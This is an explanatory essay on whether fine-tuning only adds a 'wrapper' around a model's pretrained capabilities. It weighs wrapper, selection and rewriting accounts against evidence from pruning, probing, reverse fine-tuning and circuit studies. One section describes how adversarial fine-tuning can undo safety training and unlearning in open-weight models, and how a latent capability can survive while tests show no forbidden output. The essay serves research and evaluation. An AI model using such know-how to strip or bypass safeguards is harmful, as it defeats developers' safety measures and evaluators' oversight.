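# Does fine-tuning only wrap a model's existing capabilities? The evidence for the wrapper account and its limits

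## What the wrapper claim says

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already gone through a long and general first round of training. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, answers in a set format or refuses dangerous requests. The change in the model's output is easy to see, but it is much harder to establish what happens to the abilities the model learned in the first round. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, proposed that fine-tuning rarely alters those abilities. Instead, the model typically learns a small transformation on top of them, which they called a "wrapper", and this makes the abilities themselves seem to have changed.

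### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer through connections whose strengths are called weights. Deeper layers represent the input more abstractly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of image processing, where early layers detect edges and deeper ones pick out faces or objects. The weights change only during training, while the network computes new activations for each input.

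Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the network processes some examples, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so they can end up much farther from their starting values at a high rate than at a low one.

In the first round of training, pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of text. This takes weeks or months and produces what developers call a base model. Post-training, which is mainly fine-tuning, comes next and has often taken far less computation. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, quotes figures for GPT-3 and for InstructGPT, the version OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to one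 day's work at a thousand trillion operations a second. For InstructGPT, training on example answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Those figures are for an early model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

Fine-tuning includes several methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens those that score highly on either a model of human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical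 result is correct. *WildTrace* (2026) lists these three methods as the key components of modern post-training. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) can be used with any of them. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, which Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put at less than 1 per cent of a model's parameters.

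The wrapper claim applies to a narrower range of training than the word "fine-tuning" might suggest. Jain and colleagues studied only continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often one to three orders of magnitude below the pretraining average. Their models learned from example answers and texts, without preference pairs or rewards.

### Capability and behaviour

Looser versions of the idea already existed. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly described fine-tuning as allowing models to use existing knowledge and capabilities for a given task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that the hypothesis left both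 "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so that its supporters offered seemingly unrelated arguments and its critics could exploit the vagueness. The problem also applies outside this debate. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) points out that testing models for capabilities has become its own field, with government funding and attention from regulators, while what it means for a model to have a capability remains unclear.

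Much depends on keeping capability apart from behaviour. Behaviour is what a model outputs for a given prompt. A capability is a mapping from inputs to answers that the model computes internally, over a stated range of inputs, whether or not the output shows it. Languages make a good illustration. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French and then tuned it on English alone. It soon stopped writing French. Whether it could still make sense of French was a separate question, which they tested by, among other things, giving it French text and measuring how well it predicted an English continuation. (It could, for a while longer.)

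Jain and colleagues gave the distinction a formal shape. They split each input x into a task identifier i, which fixes what the model should do, and the data d on which it should do it. In "count the a's in this string", the instruction is i and the string is d. A capability then belongs to one identifier and has a function f that assigns each piece of data its right answer. A model M with L layers possesses the capability if, for every input x = (i, d) with that identifier, there is some layer l, no later than L, at which

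Readₗ(M(x)) = f(d).

Readₗ is a linear readout, so it only takes weighted sums of the activations at layer l. The right answer has to be present at some layer of the network, in a form simple enough for weighted sums to extract.

Layer l need not be the last one, so a model can have a capability and still output something else. The wrapper claim depends on this possibility. The definition also ties a capability to a range of inputs. Jain and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds correctly as long as the sum fits into eight bits. Given 200 + 100, it overflows and returns 44, but it would be odd to say that it can't add. Similarly, a language model may recognise the sentiment of a passage in one language but not in another.

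Real capabilities will not work perfectly on every input, and Jain and colleagues present their definition as an idealisation that suits the simple, rule-generated tasks they study. A readout also shows only that the answer is present in the activations, not whether later layers use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour), Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

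### Relevance and the counting example

Suppose a pretrained model already computes a function f, and fine-tuning adds a function g, so that the model now outputs g(f(d)) for an input d. Suppose also that this output is correct on every example in the fine-tuning data, a set far smaller than the pretraining data. Jain and colleagues call the capability f strongly relevant if g(f(d)) is also correct across the whole task the examples come from, and weakly relevant if it fails outside the examples.

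Suppose a model counts how often the letter a occurs in a string, and a developer fine-tunes it to count b instead, using only strings in which b occurs exactly once more than a. The model could learn to count b, or it could keep counting a and add 1. Both methods give the correct answer on every tuning string, such as 8 for a string with 7 a's and 8 b's, so the training error is the same whichever one the model learns. On a string with 7 a's and 3 b's, counting b gives 3, while counting a and adding 1 gives 8, which is wrong.

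In symbols, f(d) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1; the general version of the task replaces 1 with any constant offset q. Counting a's is weakly relevant to counting b's because the offset holds only in the tuning data. If pretraining had also taught the model to count b's, that capability would be strongly relevant and g would be unnecessary.

To explain why training would settle on the shortcut, Jain and colleagues rely on earlier findings that networks tend to use a simple regularity when one is available and lowers the error. Adding a constant to a number the network already computes also seems to require a smaller change in the weights than building a new counter, and a low learning rate favours small changes.

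Their example in ordinary language is a film review that begins by calling the film "definitely not bad", which the model has to continue in the same spirit. The ability to recognise sentiment is strongly relevant because it identifies the opening as mild praise. The ability to spot negative words is weakly relevant. Negative words often appear in hostile reviews, so relying on them may work on most of the training examples, but here it leads the model to complain about a waste of resources.

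The paper uses "wrapper" in two senses. The narrow sense is the function g in cases where the capability is weakly relevant and specific components, such as neurons or layers in the latter half of the network, seem to carry out g. The wide sense, used in the summary of findings, is any minimal transformation that fine-tuning applies to a relevant capability. The wide sense is more useful for comparing the claim with its rivals because it doesn't specify where in the network g is. In either sense, removing the wrapper should restore the old behaviour, so without the added 1, the model counts a's again. Jain and colleagues call this a "revival".

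### Three accounts of fine-tuning

The first figure of the 2023 paper shows possible effects of fine-tuning a model to keep it from using an undesirable capability. The model might learn a minimal transformation of the capability, such as its negation. It might also lose the capability altogether, or make more use of another capability that suits the prompt. Each possibility generalizes naturally to an account of fine-tuning as a whole.

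On the wrapper account, fine-tuning mostly adds small transformations and leaves the underlying capabilities intact. The tuned counting model still counts a's, and some later part of the network adds 1 to the count.

The possibility of amplification leads to a selection account, in which a pretrained model holds many mechanisms and fine-tuning changes when and how strongly the model uses each one. A model that had learned to count both letters would come to rely on its b-counter, and fine-tuning would add nothing on top of either counter.

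Deletion is part of a broader view, called the rewriting account, that fine-tuning overwrites existing mechanisms or builds new ones. For example, the weights that used to count a's would now count b's. If the overwriting were complete, no part of the network would still count a's.

Output alone is weak evidence for choosing between the accounts. If the tuned model is given the string with 7 a's and 3 b's, an answer of 8 suggests a wrapper, though a rebuilt mechanism could also produce it. An answer of 3 could equally come from a switch to an existing b-counter or from a newly built one. Researchers therefore use pruning, probing and reverse fine-tuning to look inside the network or retrain it. Different accounts can also hold in different cases. Jain and colleagues describe fine-tuning as amplification when a strongly relevant capability is available, and reserve "wrapper" in its narrow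 sense for weakly relevant ones.

### Why the answer matters

Developers fine-tune models to refuse certain requests, and the three accounts differ on whether this training can remove the ability to fulfil them. On the wrapper account, the ability remains in the model, and anyone who removes the wrapper or finds a prompt that gets around it can use that ability. The selection account has the same practical consequence, because the unused mechanism still works. On the rewriting account, training can remove the ability, but only if it overwrites the right mechanism.

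The question is most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning have been enough to undo the best safety training and "unlearning" (training intended to remove particular knowledge). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most tamper-resistant unlearning methods have held out for several hundred steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that unlearning has obscured hazardous knowledge without removing it. These findings fit the wrapper account but do not prove it, because a model might also relearn a lost ability quickly from related knowledge that it kept.

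If post-training cannot change the underlying ability, the alternative is to keep the ability from forming. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work from 2025 in which researchers filtered text on biological hazards out of the pretraining data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to acquiring the unwanted capabilities through fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods. But filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who has already trained a model would have to start again to use it.

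Jain and colleagues warn that a company may also remove a model's safety wrapper by accident when adapting the model to a seemingly unrelated task. Testers face a related problem, because a model that never produces the forbidden output in a test may still be capable of producing it. Luo and colleagues make the same point about safety fine-tuning and argue that evaluators should examine internal representations as well as outputs.

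The accounts also differ on how much fine-tuning can add. If it only wraps or selects existing capabilities, the base model's capabilities limit what a tuned version can do, and examining the base model thoroughly enough would reveal most of what the tuned version can do. If fine-tuning builds new mechanisms, examining the base model could miss abilities that appear only after further training.

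## How pruning, probing and retraining test for a wrapper

If fine-tuning has only wrapped an old ability, researchers should be able to get the old answers back with little effort. Jain and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the tuned network, training small classifiers on its activations and retraining it on the old task. They also plotted where its attention went. The first three methods all use the correct answers to the old task, so they may supply the ability that the researchers hoped to find.

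This section again uses the example of the a-counting model that a developer tuned on strings with exactly one more b than a. The models discussed here are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. For every position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each block reads from that list and adds its result to it.

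### Pruning

Jain and colleagues prune in a single pass. They give the tuned model strings from the old task and compute the loss, a measure of error that is low when the model assigns a high probability to the correct answer. They multiply each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. They then set the K weights with the largest products to zero and measure the pruned model's accuracy on both the old task and the new one. In models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer, they prune single weights. In models that learned to count from data, they prune whole neurons, each corresponding to one row of a weight matrix.

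The product of weight and gradient comes from a first-order expansion, which estimates a function at a nearby point by following its current slope in a straight line. Let L be the loss on the old task, wᵢ one weight and gᵢ its gradient. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −wᵢ, so

L(wᵢ = 0) ≈ L(w) − wᵢgᵢ,

and therefore

wᵢgᵢ ≈ L(w) − L(wᵢ = 0).

The score estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were removed. A large positive score means the weight interferes with the old answer, and a large negative score means the old answer depends on it.

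Jain and colleagues keep the sign of the product because they want to remove only obstructive weights. Engineers who prune networks to make them smaller usually discard the sign. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, looked for deletions that would change the loss as little as possible in either direction. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) likewise takes the absolute value of the product, applied to activations. Under that rule, obstructive and essential weights both count as important, and both stay.

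A small example shows how the score works and how wrong it can be. Suppose the tuned model has two possible answers. A weight of 3 supports the old answer, and a wrapper weight of 5 supports the new one. Both weights receive an input of 1, so the old answer has a logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of 3 and the new answer has a logit of 5. The model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives the old answer a probability of 0.12 and the new one 0.88. The loss on the old answer is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, or 2.13.

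For this kind of loss, the gradient at each logit is the model's probability for that answer minus the target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other. That makes −0.88 for the old path and +0.88 for the wrapper. The scores follow:

- old path: 3 × (−0.88) = −2.64
- wrapper: 5 × 0.88 = +4.40

The wrapper has the higher score, so it is removed first. The logits are now 3 and 0, the old answer has a probability of 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. The loss has fallen by 2.08, less than half of the 4.40 that the score predicted. A fall of 4.40 was impossible, since the loss started at 2.13 and cannot drop below zero. The score overestimates the fall because it assumes a constant gradient, but the gradient for the wrapper's logit shrinks from 0.88 to 0.05 as that logit falls to 0. *A Gradient Flow Framework For Analyzing Network Pruning* (Lubana and Dick, 2020) points out that scores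 of this type are exact only for infinitely small steps, and setting a weight to zero is a large step.

Deleting several weights at once adds another error. If the wrapper consisted of two weights of 2.5 instead of one of 5, each would score 2.20. Removing the first would lower the loss by 1.65 and removing the second by only 0.43, because the first deletion would already have produced most of the reduction. Scores computed once, before any deletion, cannot reflect this difference.

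Such errors do limited harm, because the score only decides what to delete, and the evidence is the pruned model's measured accuracy. A poor ranking is more likely to make the test miss a wrapper than falsely detect one. Accuracy can also mislead, because a damaged model that always answered "9" would be right whenever the count was 9. Jain and colleagues therefore plotted the answers of a pruned Tracr model and found that it still gave a range of counts.

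A more serious worry is that the deletions themselves create the ability. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used image classifiers with random weights that were never trained. They gave each weight a score, kept only the highest-scoring fraction in every layer and adjusted the scores over many rounds with labelled images. Inside a random Wide ResNet-50 they found a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34, a smaller standard classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation. With a pretrained embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, their random subnetworks reached 98 and 92 per cent of the scores of two trained transformers. Because the weights in these subnetworks were random, the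 ability to translate came from the search that selected them.

Ramanujan and colleagues' method resembles the wrapper test more closely than it appears to. In each round, they change a weight's score by an amount proportional to the weight times the gradient. Jain and colleagues use the same product, but Ramanujan and colleagues reverse the sign because they are choosing which weights to keep.

The difference is the amount of searching. Jain and colleagues compute the product once and, in their clearest cases, delete 5 to 15 neurons. There are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 neurons out of 10,000, so the choice can carry roughly 110 bits of information about the task. Choosing which half of a million weights to keep can carry about a million bits. 110 bits seem too few to specify a procedure for counting, though they might be enough to repair one that was nearly working.

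Pruning a control model that had never learned to count a's would settle this directly. The 2023 paper has a partial substitute. Among models that had seen very little b-counting in pretraining and were tuned at the highest learning rate, pruning restored the old counts only in those whose tuning data all contained the fixed offset. Pruning the others with the same kind of labels did not bring the old counts back, so the labels alone were not sufficient.

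Even a genuine revival of the old capability doesn't establish how fine-tuning suppressed it. When the pretrained model could already count b's well, pruning after tuning at the highest rate partly restored its ability to count a's in some cases. Jain and colleagues call what they removed an "inhibitor", a wrapper that prevents the model from using the old capability. But if a second mechanism does the new task, an inhibitor of the first is hard to distinguish from the switch described in the selection account.

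### Probing

Researchers use a linear probe to try to read the old answer from the tuned model's activations. Jain and colleagues run strings through a tuned counting model and record the residual stream, 192 numbers at each position, at the answer position after each of the six blocks. For each block, they train a separate linear layer for 4,000 steps to predict the number of a's, keeping the model's own weights fixed. They then plot the probes' accuracy by block and compare the curve with the pretrained model's.

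An adapted version of the method tested whether models that write short children's stories could still recognise plot twists after being tuned to avoid them. The probe took the average of the activations over the last ten positions of a story and predicted whether the story had one particular feature, such as a twist or a bad ending.

Jain and colleagues define a capability by a linear readout, so a probe that was right on every input would satisfy their definition. The definition therefore has the same weaknesses as probing. In the counting task, for example, if every test string had one more b than a, a probe could get the number of a's by subtracting 1 from the count of a newly built b-counter. They avoid this by testing on strings without the fixed offset.

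A probe may also learn to work out the answer for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They probed ELMo, a language model of the time, for 45 part-of-speech tags. They also made a control task by giving each word one random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with random tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

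| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on real tags, but the small network could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising. This supports the 2023 paper's choice of linear probes but does not rule out memorisation, since the linear probe also reached 71 per cent accuracy on a meaningless task. Curves that compare layers also need careful interpretation, because linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), while selectivity was clearly higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

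A probe might recover counts even from a network that never learned to count. If a network spread its attention evenly over a string, the answer position would hold something like an average of the letters, and a weighted sum of that average would give the share of a's. A network with random weights might come close to this. The actual task is harder, because the model has to count only within the last 40 characters of a 250-character string, but the probe's results still need a lower bound for comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that several studies trained probes on randomised versions of a model and could still decode a good deal of information.

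For the story models, Jain and colleagues get a lower bound from a control model whose pretraining data contained no stories with twists. For the counting models, they compare the probes with the pretrained model, which gives only an upper bound. When the old capability was weakly relevant, the accuracy of these probes dropped after tuning at a higher learning rate. This is some evidence that the probes weren't doing all the counting themselves, because such probes should have been less affected by how the model was tuned.

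Control tasks do not fully solve the problem either. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to design them for whole sentences. The same difficulty would apply to counts over a string. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reasoning behind control tasks. Its probe, which prompts the language model itself, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a probe's score on random labels may not be due to the probe alone. If the activations identify the word, they already contain most of what a probe needs to look up the word's random tag.

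Researchers still use such controls, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as the baseline for reading a probe's accuracy. The better controls target a particular shortcut. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on two open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text still beat their shuffled versions.

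Even if a probe passes every such check and the number of a's really is present in the tuned model, the model may not use it. Whether it does has to be checked case by case. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example and was therefore useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's representations and found that removing a property that probes predicted accurately did not necessarily lower the model's performance much. In an earlier intervention, however, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, and this improved the model's subject-verb agreement.

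One way to check is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces an internal activation with one from another input and observes whether the output changes. Given a string with 7 a's, a model that counts the a's and has a wrapper that adds 1 answers 8. If the researcher replaces its internal count with the one from a string with 4 a's, it should answer 5. A model that has switched to a separate b-counter should not change its answer, even if a probe can still find the number of a's.

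### Reverse fine-tuning

Reverse fine-tuning, or reFT, trains the tuned model again on data from the original task. Researchers record how many steps it takes to regain its old accuracy. For the Tracr models, Jain and colleagues keep the settings of the first fine-tuning but lower the learning rate. They argue that if the ability returns even at this lower rate, this is stronger evidence that the model never lost it. AdamW, the algorithm that adjusts the counting models' weights, changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Ten thousand steps at a rate of one millionth can therefore shift a weight by only about 0.01.

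The number of steps means little without a comparison, because any network can eventually learn to count a's. For the counting task, the researchers took a model that had learned from scratch to count b's and trained it to count a's. Both models can count b's when the measurement begins, but the comparison model has never counted a's. For the stories, the researchers again used the model whose pretraining data had no twists, and trained it on stories that each had a twist.

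These comparisons answer part of the most obvious objection, that a model may relearn quickly because it has generally useful features. A model that has lost its a-counter may still be able to recognise letters, consider only the last 40 characters and turn a total into the right output token. The comparison model for the counting task needs the same skills to count b's, so if the tuned model learns faster, those skills cannot explain the difference.

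But a comparison model only controls for what it shares with the tuned model. If fine-tuning had scrambled one step of the a-counter and left the others alone, the counter would no longer work, but retraining would only have to repair that step and would easily beat the comparison model. Reverse fine-tuning measures how far the weights are from a working solution, but does not by itself show that a complete solution is still in use somewhere in the network. Probing the model before retraining helps, because a damaged counter should leave no correct total for the probe to read.

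Researchers also haven't agreed on how few steps relearning must take to count as revival. In the least favourable case in the 2023 paper, the old task took about 3,000 steps to return, against 4,500 for the comparison model at a higher learning rate. The difference is real but smaller than the phrase "a few gradient steps" in the paper's abstract suggests.

### Attention maps

In each block of a transformer, attention determines how much information each position takes from the others. An attention map is a grid of these amounts. The map for the Tracr model that counts a's is unusually easy to read, with attention going only to the a's. After the model is fine-tuned on b's, a researcher can see from the map whether attention still goes to the a's, has moved to the b's or covers both.

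Maps complement the other tests. They require no training or labels, so they cannot supply the missing ability, and they can show which stage of a computation has changed. Another Tracr model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string: its first block sorts the letters, and its last block reads off the right one. After the model was tuned at a very low learning rate to find a letter of a different rank, its maps showed that only the reading step had changed. Higher learning rates disrupted the sorting.

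However, an attention map shows where information comes from, but not what the network does with it. Jain and colleagues say that heavy attention to a letter indicates its influence only "in a crude sense", and they cite both a 2019 paper called *Attention is not Explanation* and the reply to it, *Attention is not not Explanation*. Tracr's maps are also unusually clear. In a network that has learned its task from data, several attention heads (parallel units that each produce their own map) may each do part of the computation, and no single map has to look like counting.

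### What each account predicts

Because each tool has known faults, Jain and colleagues apply several of them to the same models. Agreement between tools is most informative when they fail for different reasons. But pruning, probing and reverse fine-tuning all depend on old-task answers and mainly show whether the old mechanism has survived. Both the wrapper and selection accounts imply that it has. Distinguishing between them requires testing whether the new answer depends on the old one, using attention maps or patching.

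The table shows the tests applied, on strings without the fixed offset, to the model fine-tuned from counting a's to counting b's. Under the rewriting account, the new b-counter may be separate from the old a-counter or built from it, and some predictions depend on which of these is true.

| Test | Wrapper account | Selection account | Rewriting account | Accounts the test cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
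| Pruning a few neurons to lower the loss on counting a's | Correct counts of a's return, and the model loses the new task | Correct counts of a's return if the deleted neurons were blocking the a-counter | Correct counts of a's do not return if the overwriting was complete | Wrapper and selection |
| Linear probe for the number of a's | Succeeds, at least in the blocks before the wrapper | Succeeds if the a-counter still runs in the background | Fails if fine-tuning overwrote the a-counter; succeeds if it built the b-counter separately | All three, if the probe succeeds; selection and rewriting, if it fails |
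| Reverse fine-tuning on counting a's | Much faster than the comparison model | Much faster than the comparison model | No faster than the comparison model, unless parts of the a-counter survive | Wrapper and selection; also partial rewriting from either |
| Attention maps | Attention stays on the a's | Attention goes to the b's through heads that already did this in pretraining | Attention goes to the b's through heads that did not do this before | Selection and rewriting, unless there is a map of the pretrained model |
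| Patching in a different count of a's | The answer changes by the same amount | The answer stays the same | The answer stays the same | Selection and rewriting |

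## The case that fine-tuning changes which existing mechanism is used

On the selection account, most fine-tuning resembles the case of the model that can already count both a's and b's and only has to use the right counter. *Training Prompt Matters* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent research that divides solving a task into an "intrinsic ability", which performs the task, and an "input activating function", which activates that ability in response to the prompt. On this view, fine-tuning mainly changes the activating function.

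### How selection differs from a wrapper

A rough formula helps to compare the two accounts. Suppose a pretrained model holds mechanisms f₁, f₂ and so on, and let aₖ(x) be the strength with which the prompt x brings the k-th one into play. For data d, the output is then something like

a₁(x)f₁(d) + a₂(x)f₂(d) + …

On the selection account, fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses each of its existing mechanisms but leaves the mechanisms themselves unchanged. For example, a prompt about b's might activate the mechanism that counts b's at a strength of 0.9 after fine-tuning, instead of 0.1. On the wrapper account, fine-tuning adds a function g that transforms the output of an existing capability f, so the model's output for an input d is g(f(d)).

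A wrapper therefore acts after the mechanism has run and uses only its result, whereas a strength depends on the whole prompt, including its wording and format, and takes effect before or while the mechanism runs.

The two accounts overlap when fine-tuning only strengthens one mechanism. Doubling a mechanism's output is a function applied to that output, so it counts as a wrapper in the wide sense. A clearer way to separate them is to check whether the mechanism's answer changes. For example, a wrapper turns a count of 7 into 8, whereas using the mechanism more or less strongly leaves the count at 7 and changes only how much it affects the model's output.

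### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave an early argument for selection in language models. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that tuning mostly teaches format. A model trained on much of the internet can write like a quarrelsome forum user or a patient teacher, and tuning makes it write like a helpful assistant. If that is all tuning does, a small number of examples should be enough.

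Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared its answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated its answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with human feedback, in 65 per cent of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

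A wrapper can also be learned from few examples, since adding 1 to a count is easy, so the result counts against wholesale rewriting but doesn't favour selection over wrapping. It also rests on preferences, which depend on an answer's manner as well as its substance. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used objective benchmarks and found that scores in mathematics, coding and other skills kept rising with the number of tuning examples, following a power law. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports a similar limit. Giving a base model only the superficial part of what alignment teaches was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but the model still lagged behind the fully aligned one in school mathematics and on TruthfulQA,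 a test of truthfulness. These findings rule out the simplest version of selection, in which tuning flips a single switch, but not selection in general, because strengthening a weak mechanism might take many examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the hypothesis's vague terms with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance:

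C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program for the task when the program can also use a model's weights θ. The hypothesis claims that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. The program may contain a prompt, a few trained parameters or some tuning examples, so program length gives a common measure for arguments that once seemed unrelated. Nobody can compute the shortest length, and any program that researchers find gives only an upper limit on it.

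For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to make large models perform strongly. But models that had only been pretrained typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to reach the best performance. Post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. Picking one of a million stored mechanisms takes only 20 bits, whereas a program of several gigabytes could contain much of the ability itself, so the pretrained model may not have held a finished mechanism. However, shorter programs may exist that nobody has found, and we can't tell from length alone whether a program selects a mechanism, corrects its result or repairs the mechanism itself.

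### The same circuit before and after tuning

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined the internals of models to study entity tracking, which here means keeping track of which object is in which container. Their prompts place objects in seven boxes, with sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and end with "Box F contains the". Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned only on arithmetic, were much better at this task than the original.

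To find the circuit, or set of components that carry out the task together, the researchers replaced signals along individual paths in Llama-7B with signals from a randomised prompt. They kept the attention heads whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer, then discarded those that contributed little, which left 72. They then tested the same 72 heads in each tuned model, fixing the output of every other head at its average.

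| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model (%) | Accuracy with only the 72 heads active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored around zero. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit alone did better than the whole original Llama-7B.

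The heads also kept their functions. Some detect where in the list the correct box appears, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues identified the position heads by running the model on a prompt about the first box and inserting activations from another prompt about the third. The model should name the third object in the original prompt's list if the inserted activations carry a position, and give a different answer if they carry a box label or an object. The same heads passed this test before and after fine-tuning.

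The circuit's survival would fit the wrapper account equally well, so a second experiment is more useful for telling the accounts apart. Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B and a tuned model the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in the tuned model. Replacing the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Doing the same for the heads that pass on the position also produced a substantial gain.

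The first gain is less informative because the output of the fetching heads already contains the answer, so inserting a better answer there would raise the score regardless of what had produced it. The heads that pass on the position don't carry the object, so Llama-7B's own later layers had to produce it from the improved position signal. Those layers still had their original weights, without any correction that tuning had added. The second gain therefore came from a better signal within the circuit, and a late wrapper cannot account for it.

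However, when Prakash and colleagues ran the same search on the two arithmetic models, they found a larger circuit of 175 heads, roughly the original 72 and another hundred with the same functions. The extra heads may have had these functions before tuning, or they may have acquired them during tuning, which would mean that tuning built a modest amount of new mechanism. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism, but they caution that they studied only one task and three tuned models.

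### Forgetting as a failure to call on an ability

Neural networks often become abruptly worse at old tasks when they train on new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues and two later studies for the view that the old skills survive. According to these studies, training on a new task changes the pathways from prompts to skills, and the changed pathways conflict with those that older tasks need. A prompt for an old task may then activate the wrong skill.

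If this is right, the wording of the training prompts should matter, because different wordings would change different pathways. Shi and colleagues tuned models on the same task with 21 wordings of the same instruction. The wording hardly affected performance on that task, but it greatly affected performance on a previously trained task and on untrained ones. For example, when Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise Amazon reviews, one paraphrase of the instruction left performance on the earlier task 65 per cent lower than the original wording did, and another left it 91 per cent higher. Wordings that gave the model a low loss before training tended to do the least harm.

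A wrapper that receives only a mechanism's result has no obvious reason to depend on the prompt's wording, so these results favour selection. But they come from the models' outputs. The experiment did not trace any pathway inside a model, so the explanation in terms of pathways is an interpretation.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether a model retains knowledge it seems to have forgotten. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and other details. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about the same people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

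The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. It got nearly every answer right when they retrained it after the first 150 steps, and still got 96 per cent right when they did so at the end of the stage. The retraining could not have supplied these answers, because one invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Reverse fine-tuning on a counting task could supply the answers, because every example of counting a's helps to teach the general rule.

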